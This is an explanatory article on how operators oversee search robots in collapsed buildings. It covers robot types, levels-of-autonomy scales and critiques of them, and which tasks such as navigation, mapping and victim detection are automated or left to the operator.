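# Human oversight of autonomous search robots in collapsed buildings: levels of autonomy and the role of the operator

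## Searching a collapsed building with a robot and its operator

Urban search and rescue is the work of finding and freeing people trapped in collapsed buildings. When a building falls, slabs, beams and furniture can prop one another up and leave a void, a space inside the rubble that may hold a survivor. Rescuers search voids with dogs, listening devices and cameras on poles. Since the collapse of the World Trade Center in 2001, they have also used robots, which carry a camera and other sensors into spaces too small or too unstable for a person. Each robot has an operator, who steers, directs or supervises it.

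A robot mainly helps by extending rescuers' reach. In Robohub's *An expert on search and rescue robots explains the technologies used* (2021), the roboticist Robin Murphy, who had taken robots to 29 disasters, said that search cameras reach at most about 18 feet (5.5 m) into rubble, while ground robots have gone more than 60 feet (18 m). A robot can also enter a void that is large enough for a rescuer but that a crew would first need hours to shore up. Those hours matter because, according to *Robots to the rescue* (Allen, 2025), the chances of survival drop sharply after the first 72 hours following an earthquake or explosion.

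### The search team

The operator is one member of a larger team. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Rescue Specialist Training Manual* (2000) lists nine people. A search team manager supervises the others, sketches the site and reports to the task force leader. Two members handle dogs, and a technical search specialist uses the listening devices and cameras. A structural specialist judges what may fall, a hazardous materials specialist tests the air in the voids, a medic treats victims and teammates, and two rescue specialists drill and break openings.

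That list predates the first robot searches and does not include a robot operator. The technical search specialist has the most similar job, but operators have often come from outside the rescue services. In Venezuela in 2026, for instance, a university researcher drove the snake robot described in Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela*.

Several people depend on what the operator sees. The search team leader needs to know which spaces the robot has covered. The structural specialist can use the pictures to work out which pieces of debris hold up the rest, since pulling on the wrong one may bring down more of the building. Public Safety Canada's *Canadian Urban Search and Rescue Team Standard* (2025) requires this specialist to be a licensed engineer or hold an equivalent qualification. The medic could, in theory, examine and talk to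 a survivor through the robot long before anyone can physically reach them.

### Search robots

In 2021 the ground robot teams most often sent into rubble was a small tracked vehicle, which runs on two belts like a tank. Many of the larger tracked machines come from bomb disposal. *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (Schneider and Wildermuth, 2019) describes these as battery-powered and rather slow, with an arm for handling explosives, and notes that an operator needs quite a bit of training to drive one up stairs.

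Snake robots are thin chains of joints that undulate or roll, and they fit into gaps too small for a tracked vehicle. Their small size leaves little room for equipment. After a deployment to Mexico City in 2017, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University said that future versions should have gas sensors, and microphones and speakers for finding and talking to survivors.

A vine robot is an airtight fabric tube, folded inside itself, that grows when air pressure pushes new material out through the tip. This lets it lengthen without dragging its sides along the rubble. Alvarez Valdivia, McFarland and colleagues (2026) describe one in *SPROUT* that is 7.6 cm across and steers by inflating pouches along its sides, which shorten and bend the tube. In trials at a rescue team's training site, they used a 4 m body that grew at 0.11 m per second. *RoBoa* (Auf der Maur, Djambazi and colleagues, 2022)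 reports on a remote-controlled vine robot that went further, repeatedly locating a trapped person about 10 m into a realistic collapsed building.

Legged robots can step over debris that would snag a wheel. At a contest in Guangzhou in October 2026, four-legged robots carried heavy loads across muddy, debris-strewn courses and robot dogs located trapped people through thick smoke, according to People's Daily Online's *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (2026). A contest course is much easier to cross than the inside of a collapsed building, where the ceiling may be too low for the robot to pass.

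Small drones do most of their work above the rubble. They take overlapping photographs that software joins into a map of the whole site. They also show floors above the third storey, which a structural specialist with binoculars cannot see accurately. Murphy put the price of a drone at as little as $1,000, compared with $50,000 to $150,000 for a ground robot.

### What the operator sees and controls

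According to Schneider and Wildermuth, a typical station has a joystick for driving, a control for the robot's arm if it has one, and a video screen with controls to pan, tilt and zoom the camera. Other displays show the temperature, gas and radiation around the robot, as well as its battery level, tilt and position. SPROUT's station is simpler. It fits in a weatherproof case with a screen in the lid and an emergency stop button, and a single joystick controls both steering and growth.

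The robot's camera is usually close to the ground and shows only a narrow part of the space. A brick near the lens can fill the screen, and the operator may struggle to tell a crack from a passage when nothing in the picture has a known size. Keeping track of direction is even harder. FEMA says that working out the direction of view is the most difficult skill to master with the flexible viewing scopes that crews push through drilled holes. Robot operators have the same problem over a longer distance, after several turns in the dark.

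A map would help, but satellite positioning does not work under concrete, so the robot has to estimate its own position from its sensors. This is harder for a vine robot because its tube bends at many points and its shape is hard to determine. SPROUT's developers have been working on building maps from the robot's data. MIT News' *A flexible robot can help emergency responders search through rubble* reports that they built a simulator because they had no true measurements of the inside of a collapsed structure to check such maps against.

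A cable or radio link connects the robot to its operator and has to carry live video one way and commands the other, with little delay. A cable, or tether, is more dependable and can double as a safety line when the robot goes down a shaft, but it catches on debris and somebody has to manage the slack. Radio leaves the robot free to move until concrete and steel block the signal. The video may then freeze and the robot may stop responding.

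### One search from start to finish

The team first chooses which building to search. International teams follow the *INSARAG Guidelines* (2020) from OCHA, the United Nations office that coordinates disaster relief. Buildings where people are known to be alive come first, then those where someone may be alive, and last those that hold only the dead. Inside the building, the team looks for voids. OCHA distinguishes big voids, where a person can crawl, from small ones, where a person can hardly move, and considers survival more likely in big voids. The structural specialist advises the team on which openings it can approach safely.

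Teams search deeper into buildings at later stages of the response. In the early days, Public Safety Canada has teams search many sites quickly, going only a limited way into each, and accepts that they may not find people buried deep inside. Teams later return for a full search and enter most or all of the voids where someone could have survived.

Next the robot needs a way in, which may be a gap between slabs or a hole that the rescue specialists drill. Crews commonly drill holes 6.4 cm wide for search cameras, and Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues grew their vine robot up the side of a rubble pile and into a hole of that size. The robot also squeezed through a 3.8 cm hole in a steel plate, about half the robot's diameter. A tracked vehicle can't squeeze through like this, so the crew must find or make an opening larger than the vehicle.

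Once the robot is inside, the operator has to keep it moving. Murphy explained in the Robohub interview that the difficulty depends largely on the number of turns per metre and the size of the void compared with the robot. The surface also changes without warning. A robot may cross a concrete floor, then a shag carpet, then concrete crushed to sand, which turns to something like mud where pipes and sprinklers have leaked.

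Throughout the search, the operator looks for signs of life, such as a hand, a scrap of clothing, a movement, or a voice. Sensors besides the video camera can help. SMURF, a two-wheeled prototype from a European and Japanese project, carries video and thermal cameras, microphones, a speaker, and a chemical sensor for substances that people give off, such as carbon dioxide and ammonia. Each has limits. A microphone will not pick up a silent, unconscious person. A thermal camera cannot detect warmth through a slab, and it also shows warm objects that are not people.

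Then someone must decide whether a sign is real. Under FEMA's routine, when one dog barks at a spot, a second dog must confirm it before anyone marks the place, and a second operator must check any sound picked up by a listening device. A camera sighting usually needs no second check because the camera shows the victim directly.

That makes sense for a clear view of a face, but it doesn't help when a person is in the picture and the operator sees only debris. With dogs, a second dog searches the sector even when the first has found nothing. FEMA's instructions for cameras include no equivalent step, though the manual tells teams to combine several methods and to search again as crews open up the structure.

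The operator passes the result to the search team manager. For a find, the team marks the spot in orange paint or tape, adds it to the sketch of the site and informs the task force leader, who can send rescuers to dig. Most robot searches end without a find. As of July 2021, Murphy knew of no team that had found a living person with a ground robot, and the snake robots in Venezuela found no survivors either. Ruling out a location still helped the crews there, because they could turn to other sites. But if the team misses a living victim and reports the space empty, rescuers have a reason to leave while that person is still inside.

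The last step is to get the robot out. It cannot turn around in a tight passage, so the operator reverses it along a route that the front camera no longer shows. The crew may pull on the tether if it is not wrapped around something. A motor retracts a vine robot by winding the tube back onto its spool.

### What the work demands of a person

A robot's level of autonomy is how much of a task it does without the operator's input or consent, and this determines how much of the search the operator does by hand. Researchers have developed scales of autonomy, including one with ten levels. Most robots in use follow one of two arrangements.

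In teleoperation, the operator steers the robot directly from a distance. If a reinforcing bar sticks out of the floor, the operator sees it on the screen and moves the joystick to go around it. If the operator lets go of the joystick, the robot stops.

In supervisory control, the operator sets goals and intervenes when necessary, while the robot carries out the movements. The operator might mark a point at the far end of a basement corridor and let the robot find its way past the broken furniture, ready to stop it if the floor starts to sag. Schneider and Wildermuth also describe robots that search an area by themselves and either stop to alert the operator or finish the search and produce a map of what they found. In 2019, such robots existed only as experimental systems.

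Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what is around the robot, what it means and what will happen next. An operator who sees a grey surface at an odd angle needs situation awareness to know that the robot is sitting on a tilted slab, that the slab rests on a cracked column, and that moving another half metre forward may tip the slab.

Workload is the mental effort a task demands. It rises quickly when an operator is steering around a hole, keeping track of the tether and reading the gas display, and the structural specialist asks for another look at the last beam.

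Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for something that rarely appears. An operator who has been looking at dust and broken concrete for forty minutes may need to notice four fingertips the same colour as the rubble. People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

These demands conflict when a robot becomes more capable. Steering takes attention, and an operator busy with a stuck track may not look properly at the wall beside it. A robot that drives itself could free that attention for the search. But it could also leave the operator with little to do except watch a screen where almost nothing happens, and with a poorer sense of where the robot is when it gets into trouble. Murphy's group attributed 51% of robot failures during disaster deployments to human error, which could be a reason to take work away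 from the operator or to give the operator work that people are better at.

An operator still has to choose where the robot goes, judge whether a pale shape is a hand, and tell the team whether a void is empty. The question is what the operator must still do as the robot does more, and whether a person can do it well.

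## Scales that rank how much a machine does by itself

An operator and a robot can divide the work in many ways that fall between teleoperation and supervisory control. One robot may stop for instructions at every turn, while another searches a whole floor before reporting back. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to rank such arrangements, from full human control to full autonomy. They call the ranks levels of automation or levels of autonomy, and usually mean much the same by both.

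The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles that search, recover objects and handle tools. Divers were reaching the limits of how deep they could work, and nobody yet knew how to build a machine that could do such jobs alone, so the practical course was to add modest computer help and leave the planning and larger decisions to a person. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was a response to the popular idea that a system was either automated or not.

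### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The original table filled three pages. Most people know the shorter version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The four levels that matter most for oversight are quoted here from that paper, and the rest are paraphrased.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and does everything |
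| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | "suggests one alternative" |
| 5 | "executes that suggestion if the human approves" |
| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" |
| 7 | "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human" |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
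| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Suppose a robot has stopped in front of a gap under a tilted slab, and its software has picked the gap as the best way forward. At level 4, the robot shows the gap on the screen, and the operator drives through it or goes another way. At level 5, the operator presses a button and the robot drives itself in. At level 6, the robot enters after a countdown unless the operator stops it. At level 7, the robot goes in and then reports it to the operator.

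For oversight, the biggest step is from level 5 to level 6, because a level 6 robot goes ahead if the operator doesn't respond, while a level 5 robot waits. If the operator looks away to answer the structural specialist, a level 5 robot will still be outside the gap when they look back, but a level 6 robot will already be under the slab. Waiting does delay the search, however. At level 7, the operator can call the robot back, which helps if it has only taken a wrong turn, but not if it has already knocked out whatever was holding up the slab.

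The scale also measures two things at once. Up to level 7, each step changes who makes the choice or who can stop it. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer tells the person afterwards.

### Four stages, each with its own level

The ten levels describe one decision at a time, but a search involves more than decisions. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided a task into four stages, which roughly follow how a person handles information. The first is acquiring information by sensing and recording, for example by pointing a thermal camera at a wall. The second is analysing it by drawing inferences, such as combining laser readings into a map or working out that a warm patch is the size of a hand. The third is choosing between possible actions, and the fourth is carrying out the choice. Each stage can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

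A robot may detect and map by itself but need the operator's consent before it reports a victim or enters an unstable void. Such a robot acquires information with almost no help, because its software directs its cameras and range sensors. It also does most of the analysis, since it builds the map, marks slabs that look loose and flags shapes that may be people. Its level of autonomy in choosing what to do depends on the choice. In a sound corridor, it picks its own route and the operator sees the route on the map afterwards, which is level 7. At the mouth of an unstable void, it proposes to enter and waits for consent, which is level 5. Reporting a possible victim is also level 5, because the robot shows the operator the picture and sends no report to the search team manager until the operator agrees. Once it has consent, the robot carries out the action by itself.

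No single level of autonomy fits this robot. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend that a designer choose levels by considering first how each combination affects the operator's performance, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious a wrong decision would be. A wrong turn in a sound corridor wastes a minute or so, while entering an unstable void by mistake may result in losing the robot or bringing debris down on a survivor. This is a good reason to set different levels for the two decisions, even though both are about where to drive.

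The stages also show a gap in the rule about victims. Requiring the operator's consent before the robot reports a victim guards against false alarms, such as a warm pipe that the software mistakes for an arm. But the robot asks for consent only when its software has flagged something. If the software mistakes four dusty fingertips for rubble, the operator sees no request and has no chance to disagree. The team may then report the void empty with a living person still inside. The error happens during analysis, which this robot does almost alone, so a consent rule at the choosing stage comes too late to catch it. Preventing missed victims would require another rule, perhaps that the operator looks through the pictures of each void before anyone records it as empty.

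### Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy

A year before the four-stage model, Mica Endsley and David Kaber tested a different ten-level scale in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They too split a task into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Each level assigns each function to the person, the computer or both.

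Endsley and Kaber were especially interested in the middle levels. They hoped that a person who kept part of the task would have better situation awareness and suffer less from the out-of-the-loop problem, in which someone who has only been watching takes over slowly or poorly.

Two of their middle levels differ in who can propose routes, a distinction that Sheridan and Verplank's earlier scale barely makes because in both cases the person chooses and the machine acts. In "decision support", the operator and the computer both propose routes, the operator selects one and the computer carries it out. In a "rigid system", only the computer proposes routes, and the operator has to pick one of them. An operator who spots a safer gap that the computer has not proposed can therefore choose it only under decision support.

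The taxonomy gives a designer less freedom than the four-stage model because it offers ten ready-made combinations. It also groups sensing and interpretation under monitoring. If the robot photographs the fingertips but fails to recognise them, the taxonomy has no separate place to record that the sensing worked and the interpretation failed.

### The modes of rescue robots

People who build rescue robots tend to use shorter lists. Bruemmer, Dudenhoeffer and Marble, in *Dynamic-Autonomy for Urban Search and Rescue* (2002), describe a wheeled robot from the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory with four modes, which the operator could switch during a run:

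- In teleoperation, the robot does nothing on its own except stop if it loses communication.
- In safe mode, the operator still steers, but the robot stops just before a collision and refuses a task if it lacks the power or the sensor data to do it safely.
- In shared control, the robot finds its own way past obstacles within about 6 to 10 m, and the operator gives a general direction from time to time, often because the robot has asked for it.
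- In full autonomy, the robot plans whole routes, and the operator gives it a task such as searching an area circled on the map.

The robot ran in a mock disaster site at a 2002 competition, where its best runs were mostly in shared control. Its mapping was not yet integrated with the control system, and the operators had trouble remembering where the robot was.

Safe mode matches none of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. It lets the machine veto the person's choices, whereas level 6 lets the person veto the machine's. The operator can also overrule the machine's veto, which is necessary when the robot must push a chair aside or shove open a door to move forward. Sheridan and Verplank's distinction between sharing and trading control fits safe mode better than their numbered levels do. Sharing means that the person and the computer work on the same task at the same time, while trading means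 that one hands the task over to the other.

The mode names, such as "shared control", describe who is steering the robot but not who is looking for victims. On the Idaho robot, software combined thermal and video images to help pick out people, which could be useful whether or not the operator was steering.

Gianni, Nardi and colleagues, in *MIOM* (2016), listed the same four modes and objected that the operator could not switch between them during a mission. That objection seems mistaken, because allowing such switches was the point of the Idaho design. They also added a way for the operator to correct their tracked robot's planning as well as its movements. The operator can mark a patch of the map as harder to cross than the software had estimated, or place waypoints that narrow the search for a route. The robot then plans and drives by itself, but on a map that a person has partly corrected,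 so it is hard to say whether its level of autonomy is high or low.

### Objections to levels

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the US Defense Science Board recommended that the Department of Defense, which it advises, stop debating definitions of levels of autonomy. Robin Murphy, who had taken robots to many disasters, co-chaired the task force behind the report. According to Murphy and Shields (2012), in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, part of the task force's job was to find new opportunities to apply autonomy more aggressively.

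The task force complained that people had turned Sheridan's levels from a description into a development plan, in which a vehicle sits at one level and engineers work to get it to the next. In practice, a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and the person and the computer can divide each one differently. The Board's own definition, which *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) repeats, ties autonomy to "a particular action of a system" and not to the whole machine.

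This objection is decisive against giving a whole robot a single number, because a team that hears "level 6" cannot tell whether the robot drives itself or identifies victims by itself. It is much weaker against the four-stage model, which had allowed a separate level for each stage twelve years earlier.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) agrees with the Board and also argues that the word autonomy covers two different things. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. Early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed, because NASA feared an expensive failure and had a large team of engineers direct them closely. It is more dangerous for a machine to be more self-directed than self-sufficient, as when a search robot has permission to enter any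 void but cannot recognise a sagging floor.

Levels on different scales do not match because some scales rank what a robot can do, while others rank what it is allowed to do without approval. Li (2019), in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, ranks supervised robots by how well they perceive their surroundings and the difficulty of the tasks they can perform. A robot at the third of Li's four levels can do a specialist's work but still needs continuous supervision. The same robot might be at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale simply because its owners want to approve each step.

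The other main objection of Bradshaw and colleagues concerns how the person and the machine depend on each other. Automating part of a job takes that part away from the person, but it also requires the two to coordinate, and the person has to know what the machine is doing, why, and when it will finish. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* gives a related example, in which a high level of automation for carrying out actions creates a new supervision task.

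Two robots at level 5 may both wait for approval before entering a void but give their operators different information. One displays the crack it has found, the estimated tilt of the slab and the route it would take to get out. The other displays only a request for approval and a button. Only the first operator has much basis for a decision. That two robots at the same level can differ in this way is the strongest argument against relying on levels to describe oversight, and dividing the task into more stages does not answer it.

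### The argument of 2018

Kaber returned to levels of automation in the lead article of a 2018 journal issue. By then critics had made several complaints, some of which appear in EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Among other things, they said that designers should avoid some levels altogether and that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Kaber took the complaints seriously but wanted to keep the levels and have researchers describe each one in more detail, including how people respond to it. He repeated this aim in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019).

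Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), doubted that more detail would help. They found that only four of the 18 studies in an existing review of how levels of automation affect people's performance had used anyone other than students. In those four, they saw little evidence that the level predicted how well people would do in complex work. They suspected that the concept itself was at fault, since researchers had failed to get reliable predictions from it in some 65 years.

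Several airlines had written policies that defined levels of cockpit automation as a strict hierarchy, but dropped them after some experience. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately and in different combinations, which do not form a hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone there found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. The airline example also applies to search robots, since an operator may have automatic mapping on and automatic driving off, or the reverse.

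Endsley replied by narrowing the claim for levels. In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018), the designer sets a level for each function, and that level can change during the work as needs change, which addresses the complaint about a single fixed number. The level is also just one part of a larger model of oversight that she had introduced in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). Other parts include the range of conditions the automation can handle, how detailed the operator's commands have to be, and whether the operator can see what the machine is doing and predict what it will do next.

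Wickens (2017) also defended the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that designers could address some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others.

Endsley's version is easier to defend than the ladder that the Board rejected, but it gives the level less weight. If the display and the operator's ability to predict the robot matter as much as the level, the level alone cannot show whether oversight will work. Bradshaw and colleagues had already argued something similar, though they would put teamwork first, while Endsley keeps the level as one of the main design choices.

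### What designers still use levels for

The levels give people from different professions a vocabulary for discussing who will do what at the start of a project, before anything has been built. Kaber's timeline of design methods puts the original levels in this early concept phase and gives other methods a larger role later. Jamieson and Skraaning, who would consider discarding levels, granted that they give an intuitive description but thought the problems arose after the concept phase. Sheridan never meant the levels as instructions for design, and in his contribution to the 2018 issue he expected that large systems would still be designed mostly through experience and trial and error.

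In *Designing by Degree*, a naval study, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) used an eight-level scale from NASA to design control screens for a fleet of uncrewed boats, and gave the levels names such as "task delegation" and "goal delegation". Two naval experts tried a screen for each of these two levels in a scenario that grew more urgent, and neither preferred one screen throughout. The researchers then built a mixed version, which two more experts assessed. In this version the boats gather and interpret information largely by themselves and carry out routine manoeuvres automatically, but need approval for actions that affect safety. Four experts are too few to establish that the mixed version works better. But the levels gave the researchers a way to specify the design, which is close to that of a search robot that maps freely but needs approval before it enters an unstable void.

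In their description, "human-approved execution" can mean either that a boat acts after the operator approves or that it acts after a visible countdown runs out. Sheridan and Verplank would count the first as level 5 and the second as level 6. A team using a search robot would want to settle which one it means before the robot reaches the slab.

Theory can show that a consent rule for reported victims does not cover unreported ones, but answering questions about operators' attention requires measurements of people at work. An operator who has approved forty sensible requests in a row may approve the forty-first without looking, in which case a level 5 robot is in practice working at level 7. It also takes measurements to determine whether ten seconds is long enough to veto a move, since the operator may be watching the robot or reading the gas display.

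## Which parts of the search the robot does and which the operator does

A search robot has to stay upright, keep track of its position, choose where to go, notice a possible victim and get back out. Engineers have automated some of these functions much more than others, and published designs show what the operator still does.

Much of the detail comes from two European projects, NIFTi and TRADR. *Designing, developing, and deploying systems to support human–robot teams in disaster response* (Kruijff, Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues, 2014) describes NIFTi, a four-year project that built a tracked robot with firefighters from Italy and the German city of Dortmund. Each year the team tested it in a harder mock disaster, starting with a truck accident in a tunnel and ending with an earthquake. TRADR, a later project, used the same robot and focused on how people and robots work together over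 repeated missions.

### Crossing rubble

The NIFTi robot has a pair of tracks and four flippers, which are short extra tracks that it raises or lowers to climb. An operator who controls everything by hand has to set the flippers as well as steer, so the team automated the flippers.

The software uses a laser scan of the ground, the robot's tilt and the effort of its motors to pick one of five flipper settings and decide whether the robot goes or stops. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. The reward increased with forward speed and a person's rating of how safe the robot was, and decreased with steep tilts, jolts and too many flipper changes.

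The researchers trained the software on obstacles made from wooden pallets, then compared it with an expert operator on natural obstacles in a forest. A forest is a harder test than a laboratory floor, but logs and roots shift less than debris does.

Planning a whole route through rubble is harder than setting flippers. Gianni and colleagues had ten trained operators search a collapsed hospital in Italy for dummies and danger signs. The operators first relied on the robot's planning software, switching between its strategies when one failed. After repeated failures, they placed waypoints or drew the path themselves on the robot's 3D map. They also often slowed the robot down, since slipping tracks can carry it off its planned path and into an obstacle.

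The researchers took this caution as a sign that operators did not yet trust the automatic modes, but people also slow down on bad ground in vehicles they trust. The experiment counted how often operators used each control, and those counts cannot show which explanation is right.

In Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Robin Murphy* (2025), the roboticist describes moving through rubble as mechanically very hard, and says that concrete dust and water form an acidic slurry that corrodes cameras and the parts that move the robot. Software can adjust the flippers and drive short stretches, but the operator still has to choose a path through the worst ground and take over when the software finds no route.

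### Mapping and choosing where to look

A robot can estimate how far it has gone by counting the turns of its tracks, but the estimate is too high when the tracks slip. NIFTi's software learned corrections for different kinds of ground, which reduced the position error on rough outdoor terrain by about 68% compared with an existing method. The robot also corrected its position by fitting each new laser scan onto the map it had already built. An operator would still want to know how many metres of error remain, because diggers will go to the wrong room if a victim is marked there.

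Software can also choose where to explore. *Situational Graphs for Robotic First Responders* (Meijer, Kemmeren and colleagues, 2024) describes software developed with the Dutch police so that Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, can inspect illegal drug laboratories. The robot looks for frontiers, places where passable ground leads into unmapped space. It assigns each frontier a reward, subtracts a penalty for getting there, and goes to the one with the highest score.

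The NIFTi robot's software compared viewpoints by tracing imaginary laser beams from each one through the map and estimating how much unknown space they would cross. It then suggested the viewpoint that would reveal the most.

Both methods favour space the robot has not seen, which may not be where a survivor is most likely to be. A large empty lobby could score higher than the gap beside a crushed bed. If neighbours have said someone was asleep in that bedroom, the operator would have to overrule the software to search there first.

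The NIFTi researchers also tried to give the robot some knowledge of what people look for. In *Designing Intelligent Robots for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue*, Kruijff, Colas and colleagues gave it the positions of the windows on different models of car, so that it could work out where to stop to see inside. Three firefighters driving a robot by hand spent between 38% and 53% of their time observing, and did 65% to 98% of that observing from the kinds of position the software would pick. The sample is small, but the match suggests that the software's choices would make sense to an operator. However, the method depends on knowing an object's shape in advance, and no stored model exists for a collapsed room.

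### Detecting and confirming a victim

The NIFTi researchers found it very difficult to detect victims from ordinary camera images alone, so they combined colour, depth and temperature. Their software lines up the three kinds of image so that each point has all three values. It uses the distance to a point to work out how large a person would appear there, then adds up the evidence from skin colour and temperature within an area of that size. It uses two expected temperatures, one for skin and one for clothing, and adjusts the clothing temperature to match the surroundings.

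The detector gave false alarms when the sun heated concrete blocks to about 36 °C, close to the temperature of a person. Summer heat would make this worse. When the team took the robot to the earthquake-damaged town of Mirandola in July 2012, the air temperature was 35 to 40 °C, so a large part of the background could have looked as warm as skin.

Burial and dust make the software more likely to miss people. A person with only a hand showing takes up much less of the picture than the software is set to look for at that distance. Dust hides skin colour, and a thick layer may also hide body heat. The more deeply someone is buried, the less evidence the software has, although deeply buried people are the ones a robot is most useful for finding.

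Newer detectors, such as the YOLOv8 model on the police robot, learn to recognise people and objects from large sets of photographs. YOLOv8 learned from everyday pictures, in which most people are clean, upright and largely in view, so good results on such pictures are only weak evidence that it can detect a dusty hand between two slabs. In the 2024 version, the detector could mark a person in the image but not yet place them on the 3D map.

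Requiring more evidence before a detector flags a picture reduces false alarms but makes it miss more survivors. Suppose a robot takes 2,000 pictures and 20 of them show part of a survivor. With a strict setting, the software might flag 12 of the 20, along with 10 pictures of pipes and warm concrete. The operator has only 22 pictures to check, but the software has missed 40% of the pictures that show a survivor. With a looser setting, it might flag 18 of the 20, along with 200 false alarms. It misses only 10%, but the operator has to look through 218 pictures and still recognise the survivor in 18 of them.

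Those numbers are invented. Kruijff and colleagues illustrate the NIFTi detector with sample images and give no rate for either kind of error, so their results don't show whether a team could rely on it to declare a void empty. The team would need to know what share of people the detector misses, which can differ from the share of pictures in which it misses someone. If a survivor appears in thirty pictures, the detector needs to flag only one of them. But its errors across those pictures are not independent, because dust covering the survivor's hand, for example, would be there in every picture.

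Confirming a find is mostly the operator's job. When the police robot detects a person, it doesn't try to confirm the find but prompts the operator to take over by remote control. The operator can move the camera for a better angle or, if the robot has a speaker and a microphone, call out and listen for an answer. This works well for false alarms, which take the operator a minute or so each, but like the consent rule for reporting victims, it doesn't help when the robot fails to detect someone.

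### A controller that learns when to ask for help

Most of these designs have fixed rules for when the operator takes over. In *A Learning-Based Semi-Autonomous Controller for Robotic Exploration of Unknown Disaster Scenes*, Doroodgar, Liu and Nejat (2014) had a single robot learn from experience when the operator should take over. They aimed to avoid the weaknesses of both teleoperation and full autonomy. According to the survey *Emergency Management Systems and Algorithms* (2019), one weakness of teleoperation is that it tires the operator, who may become disoriented and make poor judgements.

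The controller uses a method called MAXQ, which breaks a large task into smaller ones and learns how to do each. The survey lists four subtasks: local navigation, going to unvisited regions, identifying victims and human control. Hong, Igharoro and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human-Robot Teams for Learning-Based Semi-autonomous Control*, describe a later version from the same research group, which adds a layer that assigns several robots to different areas. Without that layer, the tasks fit together like this:

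- **Search the scene**
  - **Go to unvisited regions:** choose a direction to explore, and use local navigation to get there.
  - **Identify victims:** use local navigation to approach a possible victim, then tag the location if it is one.
  - **Local navigation:** avoid obstacles by turning, driving forward or backing up.
  - **Human control:** the operator takes over either local navigation or one of the two larger subtasks.

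The controller chooses a subtask by estimating how much reward it will lead to. Hong and colleagues write the estimate in this form:

*Q(p, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(p, s, a)*

Here *p* is the larger task, *s* is the current situation and *a* is the subtask under consideration. *V* is the reward the controller expects while the subtask runs, and *C* is the reward it expects afterwards from the rest of the larger task. To calculate *C*, the controller considers each situation in which the subtask might end, weights its value by its probability and gives less weight to later rewards.

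Suppose the robot is driving across an open floor towards an unvisited room. It loses 2 points for time and effort if it navigates by itself and 5 if it calls the operator. The rest of the search is worth 30 points either way, so the robot carries on alone, because that scores 28 and human control scores 25.

Then the robot reaches a pile of rubble. Its software divides the surrounding ground into eight cells and classifies each by the shape of the rubble there. The robot often got stuck in similar situations in earlier runs, so it has learned to deduct 12 points for going on alone. Its own navigation now scores only 18, while human control still scores 25, so it asks the operator for help.

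The operator sees on the video that a board has caught under one track, backs the robot off it and drives it around the low end of the pile. The robot then resumes local navigation. Throughout, the robot remains responsible for choosing where to explore, so the operator only has to get it past the board.

In the other kind of handover, the operator decides whether a shape is a person when the robot cannot tell. The robot then either tags the location or goes on exploring.

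Doroodgar and colleagues tested the controller in simulations and with a real robot in mock disaster scenes of different sizes and layouts. They concluded that it worked well in unknown, cluttered surroundings. This supports the idea that a robot can learn to share tasks, though the researchers had built the test surroundings themselves.

The design handles a stuck robot better than a missed victim. The robot can tell that it is stuck because its tracks turn but its position doesn't change. It has no comparable sign when it overlooks a victim, so it does not ask the operator for help.

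Experience may not correct this error either. Researchers can count the victims a robot misses in a mock scene because they know where every victim is. In a real building, a robot may record a successful search after driving past a survivor and exploring three more rooms.

### Losing the link and getting out

The operator can control the robot only while the radio link works. A robot deep inside a building is more likely to get stuck and to lose its signal, so it may be unable to request help when it most needs it. While the link is down, the operator can influence the robot only through settings chosen beforehand, such as how long it should wait before trying to come back.

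A robot that loses its link usually stops, as the Idaho laboratory's robot did in teleoperation mode. Stopping prevents the robot from driving into a hole but leaves it where there is no signal. Designers therefore try to prevent the loss. The robot that Gianni and colleagues used could map the strength of its radio signal, so the operator could keep to areas with good coverage. NIFTi's team placed a powerful antenna near the entrance to the site and had few problems, but they mostly worked in large open spaces.

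The operator also has to notice when the link has failed. *Persistent Expectation Management in Human-Robot Teaming (WP5)* (Kruijff-Korbayová, Racioppa and colleagues, 2018) reports that users of TRADR's display could not tell robots that were taking part in the search from robots that had lost their connection. The developers then added a label showing whether each robot was online. Without such a label, a team could be waiting for results from a robot that has stopped searching.

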